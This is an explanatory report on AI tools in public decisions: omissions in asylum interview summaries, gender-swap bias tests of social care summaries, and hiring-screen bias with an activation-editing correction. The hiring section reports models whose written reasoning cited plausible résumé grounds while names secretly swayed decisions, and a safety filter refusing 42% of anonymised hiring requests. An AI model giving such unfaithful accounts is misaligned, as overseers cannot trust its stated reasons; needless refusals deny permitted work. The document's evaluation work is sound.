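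Both experiments planted wrong statements, which are easier to catch than omissions. An applicant might say on page 12 that the police arrested him in one year, give a different year on page 38, and explain on page 41 that the first date came from his own country's calendar. A summary that included both dates but not the explanation would make him look unreliable, yet a caseworker who checked each sentence against the transcript would find support for all of them. To find the omission, the caseworker would have to read page 41 and recognise that it matters. Page references would make false claims quicker to check, but they can't point to a passage that the summary leaves out.

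The barristers suggest a tool that labels the transcript instead of summarising it, for example by listing the paragraphs in which the applicant describes torture. The index could also miss a passage, but it would point caseworkers to the applicant's own words.

The number of decisions that bad summaries could affect depends on how often summaries are seriously wrong and how often caseworkers fail to notice. If 15% are seriously wrong, 750 decisions in every 10,000 rest partly on a false or incomplete account when caseworkers miss half of the bad summaries, and 150 when they miss a tenth. The Home Office has estimated how often summaries fail, but not how often caseworkers miss the fault. Its pilot could not measure this because the specialists had removed the bad summaries. The Home Office could test caseworkers safely on closed cases by giving them old transcripts with summaries from which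 a specialist had deleted an important fact, and counting how many noticed.

Officials can miss even invented documents, which a search would expose. In a 2026 extradition case, the Crown Prosecution Service cited two court judgments that did not exist. Rowe's *CPS caught citing ‘non-existent’ cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says* reports that prosecutors told the judge AI had probably produced them, but that the critical failure was that a lawyer had not checked them. РИА Новости's *СМИ* (2026), relaying a Guardian report from July, describes a decision to refuse asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child that cited a document invented by AI. No evidence has emerged that either Home Office tool produced the document.

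Careful review also takes staff time. Between June and December 2025, before the summaries went into general use, the independent inspector of borders and immigration (ICIBI) inspected the quality of asylum decisions for *An inspection of asylum casework*. EIN reports that the backlog had continued to fall, but the quality of decisions had declined to an "unacceptable level". Caseworkers whose decisions are already suffering are unlikely to have much time to check summaries.

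Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that a shortage of staff made keeping a human in the loop "untenable": "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He was talking about AI agents with minimal permissions on closely monitored networks, not about decisions on people's claims. The substitutes he proposed, tight permissions and continuous monitoring, can limit what an agent does to a computer system, but they would not reveal that an interview summary had left out an arrest.

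### Fairness, disclosure and data protection

The barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, completed their opinion in February 2026, and Open Rights Group published it in March. They do not argue that using AI in asylum cases is unlawful in itself. On the evidence available to them, caseworkers were still making the decisions. The barristers saw no legal problem with caseworkers using a summary if they also properly consider all the original material.

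The barristers' main public law argument is that a caseworker must take every relevant fact into account. If the summary leaves one out and the caseworker does not read the full transcript, the decision may be unlawful even though a person signed it. A decision that relies on a false statement in a summary may also be unlawful because of a material error of fact. The barristers also argue that the Home Office has a duty to make proper enquiries before adopting such tools, including measuring how often they are wrong and checking whether they affect the quality of decisions and whether a safer alternative would save as much time.

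On fairness, they argue that applicants have a right to know that AI is being used and how, and to see the summary. The applicant is the person most likely to spot a mistake in it. The Home Office gives applicants the transcript but not the summary. It said in a freedom of information reply that it would not tell applicants about the tool because the summary is an additional aid and caseworkers must still review the whole transcript. In April Norris told Parliament that the department does not give claimants details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this.

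Both sides therefore make an assumption about whether caseworkers read the full transcript. If they do, the summary resembles an official's private notes, and the argument for disclosing it is weaker. If they rely on the summary instead, the applicant is answering a case partly based on a document they have never seen. The Home Office has a rule that supports its assumption but has published no measurements of what caseworkers do. According to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), the department also does not require caseworkers to check the tools' output against the original material.

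The data protection argument depends less on caseworkers' habits, because an inaccurate summary could breach the law even if the caseworker ignored the summary. A summary of an asylum interview is personal data, often about religion, politics or sexuality. British law requires such data to be accurate and its processing to be transparent, and gives people rights to see their data and have errors corrected. The law exempts cases where these rights would be likely to prejudice immigration control, but the barristers could not foresee how the exemption would apply here.

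The Home Office responded to the opinion by saying that AI "will not decide asylum claims" and will support faster, high-quality decisions by trained officials, according to Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*. The response does not address whether applicants should see the summaries. The department says it has assessed the tools' effects on equality and complied with its legal duty, but it has not published these assessments, and it has released its data protection assessments only in redacted form. When asked about independent audits, Norris mentioned only internal testing, the inbox and follow-up evaluations by the department's own analysts. Neither tool appears in the government's public register of algorithms.

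The opinion is advice commissioned by a campaign group, and a court might disagree with it. According to EIN, those who wrote it believe applicants could use its findings to challenge decisions in which the tools played a part. Such a challenge would be hard to begin, because the Home Office does not tell applicants that it used AI in their case. No court appears to have ruled on whether either tool is lawful by early December 2026. The borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections, and the Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations.

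## Care record summaries: testing for bias by changing only the person's gender

Checking a summary against its source can reveal a missing fact, but not whether the model would have kept that fact for a different person. This matters in adult social care because English local authorities help older and disabled people according to need, which social workers judge partly from written records.

AI tools now draft many of these records. Beam's Magic Notes records a meeting and produces a transcript, a summary and suggested actions. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that 85 British councils use it. According to Newcastle City Council's transparency record, *Magic Notes*, an OpenAI language model writes the summaries, and staff must check each one before pasting it into the case file.

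Such checks work best on glaring errors. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that they had caught false reports of suicidal thoughts. Parker (2026), of the same institute, warns in *Scribe and prejudice* that slight but persistent gender bias may be harder to spot. A social worker who reads that Mrs Smith is managing despite her limitations cannot know that the model would have called a man with the same record disabled. A counterfactual test changes only the person's gender in the record and generates a second summary to compare with the first.

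### How one note becomes a pair

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics (LSE) ran this test on real records, starting with those of 3,046 older people receiving care from a London authority. The texts were "pen portraits", in which social workers describe a person's needs at an assessment. Rickman kept portraits of 200 to 500 words and removed those that would not describe a comparable situation after the person's gender was swapped, such as notes mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy.

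Llama 3, a language model from Meta, first copied each note with the spelling and punctuation corrected, then rewrote the corrected copy with the other gender. For example, a note about an 87-year-old Mrs Smith who cannot move around her flat unaided became an otherwise identical note about Mr Smith. Without the first step, only the original version would have contained the social worker's typing errors. A program then counted the sentences and the words in each sentence, leaving out gendered words such as "man" and "woman", and Rickman discarded any pair whose counts differed. This left 617 pairs, 361 from notes about women and 256 from notes about men.

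Four models then summarised both versions: Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, and Google's T5 and Meta's BART, both from 2019. Each model used six length settings, giving 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries.

The test applies a standard called counterfactual fairness, which the computer scientist Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. For a record *x* and every possible output *y*, it requires that

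P(output is *y*, given *x* with the person as a woman) = P(output is *y*, given *x* with the person as a man).

The standard requires only that each possible summary be equally likely for both versions of the note. The two summaries can still differ in wording. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so even two summaries of the same note would differ. Nobody can list every possible summary, so Rickman compared the tone, themes and individual words of the generated summaries.

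### Tone, themes and words

Rickman measured tone with sentiment analysis software, which scores how positive or negative a sentence is. The software could itself be biased, so Rickman tested three programs on the paired notes before any model had summarised them. Rickman dropped one program because it scored otherwise identical notes differently depending on gender. For the other two, Rickman used a regression to estimate the effect of gender under each model, giving each note its own baseline and adjusting for the length setting.

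Both programs rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men. The gap was about four percentage points on the program that labels each sentence only as positive or negative. Llama 3 had no significant gap on either program. A more positive tone is no advantage to someone who needs care, since a summary that leaves out her illnesses will sound more positive. But the two programs' scores were almost uncorrelated (0.09), so tone alone is weak evidence of bias.

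The theme counts are easier to interpret. Rickman compiled lists of words for four themes and counted how often those words appeared in the summaries. In the paired notes, these words appeared equally often for men and women, so any difference must have come from the summarising.

| Theme words | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
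| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma's summaries of men contained about 5% more words on physical health and 8% more on mental health than its summaries of women. Llama 3's word counts for men and women differed by little more than 1% on any theme, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The significance tests for themes probably overstate the certainty somewhat, because they treat each word as separate evidence even though a summary that mentions dementia once may well mention it again.

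The analysis of single words was stricter. For each word, a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, estimated

log(expected count) = constant + β × (1 if male, 0 if female) + effect of length setting + effect of the note.

For "unable" under Gemma, β was 0.30, which means the word was 35% more frequent in men's summaries (e^0.30 = 1.35). With thousands of words to test, some would differ by chance, so Rickman also compared the total counts, using a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among the words reported. The number of words that passed both tests, as required, was 34 for Gemma, 21 for BART, two for T5 and none for Llama 3.

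| Word in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| describe | 3,295 | 1,764 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| able | 689 | 848 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

The largest differences are in style. Gemma's summaries of women more often began by saying that the text describes Mrs Smith's care needs, while those of men more often said directly that Mr Smith has care needs. When length is limited, opening with a reference to the text leaves less room for diagnoses.

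The words that attracted most attention were much rarer. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, and "disabled" appeared in at most one in 200 of the summaries for men. The 62 extra uses of "complex" amount to about one for every 60 summaries for men. Gemma also used "able" more often for men, which does not fit the idea that it always emphasises men's needs. Its bias was therefore a modest average tendency, though it could still affect many people if councils used such a model for every record.

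BART added a sentence to one woman's summary that described her as making unwise decisions about her care, but left it out of the matching man's summary. The word "unwise" appeared 12 times for women and five times for men. These numbers are too small for the difference to be statistically significant, but Rickman points out that a single such sentence could influence a care professional.

### One pair of summaries

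One published pair of Gemma summaries describes an 84-year-old who lives alone. The man's summary says he has a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the woman's summary says "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care."

A manager deciding whom to visit first would probably choose the man. His summary gives three reasons for concern, including that nobody is providing care, while hers reduces them to "limitations" and adds a reassurance. Every statement in both summaries could be true, because a person can wash and dress without help and also have poor mobility, so a claim-by-claim accuracy check like the one described for asylum interviews might pass both.

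This pair alone cannot prove bias, because Gemma might have produced an equally large difference by summarising the woman's note twice, and Rickman chose the published examples to illustrate the pattern. The evidence for bias is that the differences tend to go in the same direction across thousands of summaries. Rickman also repeated the analysis on about 400 artificial notes, where Gemma again mentioned health more often for men and Llama 3 again showed no significant difference.

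A difference between two summaries also doesn't show which is more faithful to the note. Gemma could have left out women's illnesses or invented illnesses for men. Rickman searched the notes and summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented diagnoses across all four models, 11 of them for women, so it is more likely that Gemma left out women's illnesses. The search doesn't show whether "complex" was a fair description of the man's history.

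### From a difference in wording to a difference in care

Because Rickman's paired records differ only in the person's gender, the design can identify a cause: the consistent differences under Gemma came from the model's response to gender. If an authority compared its summaries of real men and women, any difference might instead reflect their health, their age or the way social workers write about them. Llama 3 is a useful control because faulty pairs or biased word lists should have produced differences in its summaries as well.

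The argument that women might receive less care is plausible, since authorities allocate care by need, but Rickman did not study how social workers make decisions after reading the summaries. Meeting the person might correct a misleading first impression, though Rickman doubts that it would do so entirely. An experiment could provide more evidence by randomly giving social workers either the man's or the woman's summary and asking how urgent the case is and how many hours of care it needs.

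The study also did not establish that councils use the models it tested. Shein's *Study* (2025), an article on the technology site eWeek, reported that more than half of England's councils use AI systems that may downplay women's health needs. LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), says that over half of councils use large language models but that it is "unclear which specific models" they use. Rickman's paper gives no figure for council use and does not say that any council uses Gemma. Shein's sentence combines a claim about how many councils use language models with a finding about one model. In a smaller error, the LSE release describes 29,616 pairs of summaries when there were 14,808.

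Some of the confusion began with the study's lay summary, in which Rickman describes the aim as evaluating the models "used to evaluate the care needs of the elderly". Newcastle's tool uses a model from a different company, and it summarises recorded conversations rather than written notes. Rickman's result therefore gives councils a reason to test their tools, but they can't infer from it what the tests would find.

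### Newer models and attributes that are harder to swap

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a gender-swap test of a product that social workers use. Community Care describes an evaluation of Magic Notes that drew on usage and feedback from 91 staff in three councils. Staff reported inaccuracies and unfounded assumptions in the summaries, but their feedback could not show how the tool would have described the same person with a different gender.

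The closest repeat with newer models comes from American government. Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, had eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta summarise 182 public comments on proposed environmental rules. They added an invented name and occupation to the start of each comment and repeated the name as a signature at the end. Across more than 106,000 summaries, gender had no detectable effect.

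The commenter's occupation did affect the summaries. When a comment came from a "street vendor" instead of a "financial analyst", the summary was about 1% less similar in meaning to the original and used language 0.7 school grades simpler. These effects are small, but they persisted across names, prompts and both agencies whose comments the researchers used.

The finding on gender is encouraging, but it may not carry over to care records. In the comments, gender appeared only in the writer's name and had nothing to do with the argument. In a care record, it appears in almost every sentence, next to descriptions of the person's body and family. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found stable sex biases that differed between current models.

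Swapping names can give misleading results in tests for racial bias. Kim and colleagues used two names for each combination of race and gender. Apparent race effects changed greatly depending on how the analysis treated individual names, so the models may have been reacting to a particular name rather than to race. A test for ethnic bias would need many names per group. A care record may also reflect ethnicity in details other than the name, such as first language, food, religion and migration history. Changing only the name may make the record implausible, but changing these details too may alter the person's needs.

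Disability is harder still to test, because it is often the reason for the care. If a tester replaces blindness with good sight, the summary ought to change. The test is possible only for a disability that doesn't affect the needs in question. For example, a tester could add deafness in one ear to the record and check whether the model still reports the person's falls the same way.

Even a gender swap can change more than the gender of the person being tested. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical triage, includes a gender-swapping prompt that also turns wives into husbands and mothers into fathers. "His wife gives him his tablets" becomes "her husband gives her her tablets", so any change in the summary could be due to the patient's gender or the carer's. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that assess emergency patients, separates the effects of gender and first name by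 testing one version that changes both and another that changes only gender. Both that audit and Rickman's study exclude cases in which sex is medically relevant, so neither can show how well a model handles them.

### Testing before purchase and after every update

An authority could run such a test with only black-box access. It could start with Rickman's published code and artificial notes, which contain no personal data, and then use several hundred of its own records. Using its own records would need a lawful basis and an agreement on where the supplier processes and stores them. Rickman had to keep the real records in a secure environment with limited hardware, which is one reason the notes were so short.

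The authority should test the whole product, not just the underlying model. Camden Council's *Adult Social Care use of BEAM/Magic Notes* explains that the summaries depend on built-in prompts agreed with the council, and experiments on hiring show that a bias may not appear until the prompts are realistic. Magic Notes takes audio as input, so the supplier would have to let the council submit written transcripts, or the council would have to record actors reading both versions. Recordings would also test whether the speaker's voice affects the summary.

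To count omissions, the authority can use the method described for asylum interviews, with social workers listing the needs in each note that could affect care. Care users could also help, as Nesta, a British innovation charity, found that some wanted to help test and review Magic Notes summaries. Checkers who don't know the purpose of the test can then mark which of the listed needs each summary includes.

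Suppose 600 notes mention a serious fall, and the model summarises each note twice, once with the person as a man and once as a woman. Both summaries include the fall in 480 pairs and neither does in 30. In 60 pairs only the man's summary includes it, and in 30 only the woman's. If gender made no difference, the 90 disagreements should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tests. The model mentions the fall in 90% of men's summaries and 85% of women's, and the true gap is probably between two and eight percentage points. The authority should decide in advance how large a gap it will accept, and use enough notes to detect any larger gap. Summarising some notes twice without changing the gender would show how much the summaries vary at random.

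A council can rerun the same pairs whenever the supplier changes the model, the prompts or the summary template. Llama 3 and Gemma gave very different results despite being of the same generation, so a pass for one model is weak evidence that its replacement would pass. On the risk of unfair outcomes, Newcastle's record cites staff checks and the supplier's figure of 98% transcription accuracy, but lists no comparison of summaries between groups. Outside companies manage the models, according to the record, which does not name a version. The council may therefore not learn of a change unless its contract requires the supplier to announce it.

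## AI in hiring: bias that appears in realistic tests, and its removal inside the model

American federal agencies take 87 days on average to hire someone, and the government wants to cut this to 80, according to Adam Starr's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. Starr is chief information officer of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, and he thinks agencies have been too cautious about using AI to speed up hiring. In a memo of 27 August 2026, OPM's director urged agencies to adopt AI at every stage of the process.

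The memo *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) deals mainly with the "high-impact" category in federal AI rules. An AI use is high-impact, and requires extra risk checks, when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone. The rules presume that job screening is high-impact, but an agency can rebut the presumption by documenting why its own use is not.

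Kupor argues that résumé screening is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the applicant's record, because that review, rather than the AI output, then justifies the decision. In the memo's example, the AI finds and summarises the relevant parts of an application, with references to the originals. The official reads the whole package, decides, and gives reasons based on the documents. Kupor extends the argument to tools that score and rank applicants, provided that an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers. If officials in practice sign off on the AI's output without reviewing the record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

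One condition is that the official would reach the same result from the source documents. This is hard to verify in a close case, because the documents could support either decision and an official who has already seen a recommendation can find honest reasons to follow it.

### How people use a biased recommendation

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. The researchers used work histories that other people had rated as similarly good, and signalled race through names and membership of student or ethnic associations. Participants chose White and non-White candidates equally often when they had no AI recommendations or when the recommendations favoured neither group. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants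 did too, up to 90% of the time. Some did so even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

The experiment shows a weakness in the independent-review argument. Participants had the full résumés and could have used them to justify almost any choice, yet the AI's recommendation determined which group they chose. However, the candidates were about equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by following the AI, and the experiment does not show that they would have passed over a clearly better applicant.

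Recruiters may do better. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), their review removed much of the gender bias in AI recommendations, but not all of it. On a scale where higher is fairer, the AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on their own. They scored 0.791 after recruiters reviewed them, and recruiters' own searches scored 0.813. Because review removed almost none of the bias in the other study, an agency can't assume either result for its own staff, so the model's initial bias also matters.

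### A simple test and a realistic one

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, measured this in an experiment with no real employer or applicants. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four models with public weights: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3. The experiment used 120 real résumés from information technology, though most runs used only 111 because the longest took too much memory. They gave each résumé names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman, changed nothing else, and asked the model whether to interview the candidate. Rickman used the same counterfactual test on care records.

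Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest was a three-paragraph statement on fair hiring. The other two were a requirement that demographic characteristics not influence the decision in either direction and a request to check for hidden assumptions. With a simple prompt, the average difference in interview rates between Black and White candidates was 2 percentage points or less for every model. Earlier studies had found the same and concluded that such instructions work.

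Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of company culture copied from its careers page. With Meta's details, the race gap rose to between 7 and 9 points for the three commercial models and to nearly 12 for Mistral. The gap reached 15 points in single runs with one instruction.

All the substantial gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the passages on diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted those passages. The gaps also appeared with descriptions from General Motors and Palantir.

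No instruction was reliably the best. With Meta's details, the short legal reminder left GPT-4o with a race gap of 1 point and Claude 4 Sonnet with one of 11 points. Asking the commercial models to write out their reasoning before answering removed most of the race gap, but the gap returned when the prompt added that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. The published results show that bias can persist despite the instructions, but they don't show how much bias the instructions prevent, because they include no run without an instruction.

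The realistic test showed more bias partly because the models accepted fewer candidates in it. Mistral accepted 87% with the simple prompt and 40% with Meta's details. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few candidates are close enough to the threshold for a name to matter. If Mistral's preference had been as strong on the log-odds scale in the simple test as in the realistic one, the simple test would have shown a gap of about 5 points, compared with nearly 12 in the realistic test. The gap was actually 2, so the preference itself was also stronger in the realistic test. The acceptance rate explains even less of the difference for GPT-4o, which accepted about 75% of candidates in the simple test and 59% in the realistic one. An agency that tests a screening tool should still set it to reject about the same share of people as it will in use, or the test may miss most of the bias.

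### Other tests of hiring bias

Researchers have found gaps in the opposite direction among human employers. In an American field experiment from the early 2000s, applications with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than identical ones with typically Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar test on 14 language models, using 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points. Every model from 2024 or later either had no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. The pattern for gender was similar. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender.

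Gao and colleagues think that behavioural training first overcorrected the bias in ordinary text and later became more accurate. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by comparing the same model before and after such training.

These gaps are much smaller than 12 points, although the prompts named real companies and contained no instruction against bias. The prompts did not describe a company's culture, which may explain the difference. The largest figures from Karvonen and Marks are therefore best read as the amount of bias a plausible prompt can produce, not the usual bias of a hiring tool.

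A partial replication, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), found bias in the same direction. It reused the résumé data with seven models that wrote out their reasoning. Five of the seven favoured women and five favoured Black-sounding names, generally by 3 to 5 points.

Later work also supports the finding that instructions are unreliable. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used 60 Japanese-format résumés and found that all five models tested favoured women, and that an instruction to be neutral made no meaningful difference. Hiding the names led GPT-4o's safety filter to refuse 42% of the requests. In *RupeeBias* (2026), where models estimated salaries for people in India, a fairness instruction reduced bias in most models but increased it in one, GLM 5.1, in both English and Hinglish.

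### Reasons that would fit either decision

OPM's conditions require any reasons an AI tool gives for a recommendation to cite specific material in the application. Two answers published by Karvonen and Marks show why this does not protect against bias. Claude 4 Sonnet assessed the same résumé under two names. The applicant was an IT specialist with about 20 years of mostly military experience and a degree in electrical engineering. Under the name Tamika Williams, the model recommended an interview, citing transferable core skills. Under the name Todd Baker, it recommended rejection, citing the military background, the résumé's format and the lack of experience at a modern technology company.

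As with the paired care summaries, an official who checked either answer against the original would find most of it supported. The official would need to see both answers to tell that the name had changed the decision.

Claude's decision changed with the name for 63 résumés in this setting, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor. A companion post, *Race and gender bias as an example of unfaithful chain of thought*, reports that Karvonen and Marks examined more than 1,000 responses from three models, using keyword searches and a GPT-4o review, and found no sign of the bias in any of them. The problem also occurs outside hiring. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X sometimes answer yes to both and give a coherent argument each time.

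Arcuschin and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related attribute in 6% of its responses and Grok 4.1 Fast in 67.5%. But Grok's mentions do not show how the information affected its decisions. In loan decisions, it noted applicants' demographics and called them irrelevant, which may or may not have been true. Testing whether demographics affect hiring decisions still requires comparing a model's decisions on paired résumés.

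### Moving an activation to a neutral value

Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the bias by changing the model's activations, which are the lists of several thousand numbers that each layer produces for every word or part of a word. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers have found that many concepts, including a person's gender, correspond roughly to a direction in this space. If two texts are identical except that one is about a woman and the other is about a man, their points differ mainly along that direction.

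The correction, a form of concept editing, takes four steps, which the researchers carried out separately for race and for gender at every layer.

1. Run the model on texts about two contrasting groups, such as men and women, and average the activations for each. This gives two points, **r**₊ and **r**₋. The texts were short invented scenarios that Anthropic researchers had published earlier, not résumés.
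2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, so that the most variable ones do not dominate, and scale the whole to length 1. The result is the direction **u**.
3. Find the neutral value *b*, which is halfway between the two groups along this direction: *b* = ½(**r**₊·**u** + **r**₋·**u**). The dot product **r**·**u** measures how far along the direction a point lies.
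4. While the model reads a résumé, replace every activation **v** with

**v**′ = **v** − (**v**·**u** − *b*)**u**.

The term in brackets is the distance between the activation and the neutral value *b*, measured along **u**. Subtracting that distance along **u** moves every candidate to *b* in that direction and leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to **u** unchanged. To correct for both attributes, the software subtracts one term for race and one for gender.

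For example, suppose activations consist of two numbers that normally vary by the same amount, and the average activation is (5, 6) for texts about women and (2, 2) for texts about men. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so **u** is (0.6, 0.8). Along this direction, the women's average is 5 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.8 and the men's is 2.8. The neutral value is the midpoint, 5.3.

A résumé with a woman's name produces the activation (6, 4), which lies at 6.8, or 1.5 above neutral. The correction subtracts 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (5.1, 2.8). With a man's name, the same résumé produces (3, 0), which lies at 1.8, or 3.5 below neutral. The correction adds 3.5 × (0.6, 0.8) and also gives (5.1, 2.8). The rest of the model receives the same numbers in both cases, so it cannot treat the candidates differently. In a real model, the two versions also differ slightly in other directions, so the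 match is only approximate.

A simpler method would remove the whole component along **u**, which is the same as setting the neutral value to zero. In the example, this would move both résumés' activations far from either group's average, to values the model rarely produces. Moving them to the midpoint is a smaller change. In early trials, removing the whole component did little harm to Gemma-2 and Mistral, but the Gemma-3 models stopped giving usable answers.

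### What remained after the correction

With the correction, the remaining bias was typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The table below gives the results for race with Meta's details, calculated from the published acceptance rates. A positive gap means that Black candidates were accepted at a higher rate. Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects, to check whether the correction damaged the model's general abilities.

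| Model | Gap, simple prompt | Gap, Meta details | Gap after correction | Candidates accepted, before → after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 40% → 33% | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 54% → 67% | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 83% → 87% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 80% → 79% | −0.5 |

The correction also worked when the résumés contained no names. Karvonen and Marks replaced the personal details with membership of an alumni group from either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or Georgetown or Emory. Mistral and the smaller Gemma-3 model favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates by about 7.6 points, a bias that deleting names from applications would not have prevented. The correction reduced the gap to 1 point for Mistral and 2 for Gemma, now in favour of Georgetown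 and Emory. A college can signal prestige as well as race, but the correction used a direction derived from other texts about Black and White people, so it probably would not have closed the gap unless the models were responding mostly to race.

The upper limit of 2.5 points can understate the bias an employer would see. An employer would use one anti-bias instruction, but each figure is an average over four, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out. After the correction, the smaller Gemma-3 model favoured women by 5.4 points with one instruction and men by 3.2 with another. The correction reduced its average gender gap, ignoring direction, only from 2.6 points to 2.3. Some of this variation is noise. Each run compared about 222 pairs, and if the model gave the two candidates different decisions in 20 of them, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 4 points. The improvement for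 race is too large to be noise. Mistral's average racial gap, again ignoring direction, fell from 11.6 points to 1.9.

The acceptance rates also cast doubt on Karvonen and Marks's view that the changes in the realistic setting came mainly from removing bias. Their explanation is plausible for Mistral, which accepted 34% of White and 46% of Black candidates before the edit and about 33% of both afterwards. But the smaller Gemma-3 model went from accepting 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates to accepting 67% of both. Removing a preference for one group should not make a model more lenient towards both, so the edit must have changed something else in how the model judged candidates. This model also had the largest fall in MMLU score. An employer who applied such a correction would have to reset the threshold and recheck the decisions.

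### Transfer to other tasks, and the comparison with retraining

Karvonen and Marks's directions came from invented scenarios and worked on real résumés, a better result than in an earlier study. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) identified the part of a model's activations that represents race in university admissions and used it to correct hiring decisions. This cut their measure of bias by 63% in a Gemma model but had no meaningful effect in Llama 3.2, and they concluded that a model may represent race differently for each kind of decision. Karvonen and Marks tested larger models and edited every layer, but it is unclear whether these differences explain their better results.

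*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) reduced gender bias with a related method that needs no labelled examples, and extended the method to racial bias. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Bashir, Chandna and Sen, 2025) studied the older models GPT-2 and Llama 2 and found that removing the internal components responsible for bias also made the models worse at other language tasks. Those components changed after further training, even when the training had nothing to do with bias, which is a reason to repeat the tests after every update.

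The obvious alternative is to retrain the model on examples of fair decisions. Karvonen and Marks did not test this, and there appears to be no published comparison for hiring. According to a reply to a reader's question on the companion post, the invented scenarios would make poor training material because the models already treated both groups alike in them and would have had nothing to learn. Retraining would need a new set of cases in which the bias appears.

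The nearest comparison is for a different fault, the tendency to accept a bad logical argument because its conclusion is believable. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing activations with retraining. On English problems, one model scored 95.0 with editing and 98.6 with retraining on a measure combining accuracy and bias, and another scored 98.3 and 98.8. If hiring were similar, retraining would be at least as good as editing, and the main advantage of editing would be that it needs little computation and no biased examples. These figures do not show whether a retrained model would stay fair when the prompt changed, which is the more important question.

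A model can make equal decisions across groups while still distinguishing between them internally. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant difference between demographic groups in hiring rates, but found one in an internal signal of expertise that can change hiring decisions. A different prompt might turn such a difference into unequal treatment. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a way to test for this risk in credit decisions, which is to add the average difference between two groups' activations to the model's activations in individual cases and count how many decisions change.

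Both this test and the correction need white-box access, so Karvonen and Marks could correct the four models with public weights but not GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. An agency that rents a commercial model can run the paired-résumé test with its own prompts and job descriptions, but would have to ask the supplier to edit the model.

### Attributes nobody looked for, and rankings nobody checked

The correction removes only the attributes that someone has chosen. Karvonen and Marks covered race (Black and White candidates) and gender (men and women), but not age, disability, pregnancy or other ethnic groups. An agency would need a direction for each of these, and some do not have two clear opposites.

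Other biases would not occur to most people. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that language models prefer résumés they have written themselves, a bias that no correction for race or gender would affect. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who wrote their résumés with the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own.

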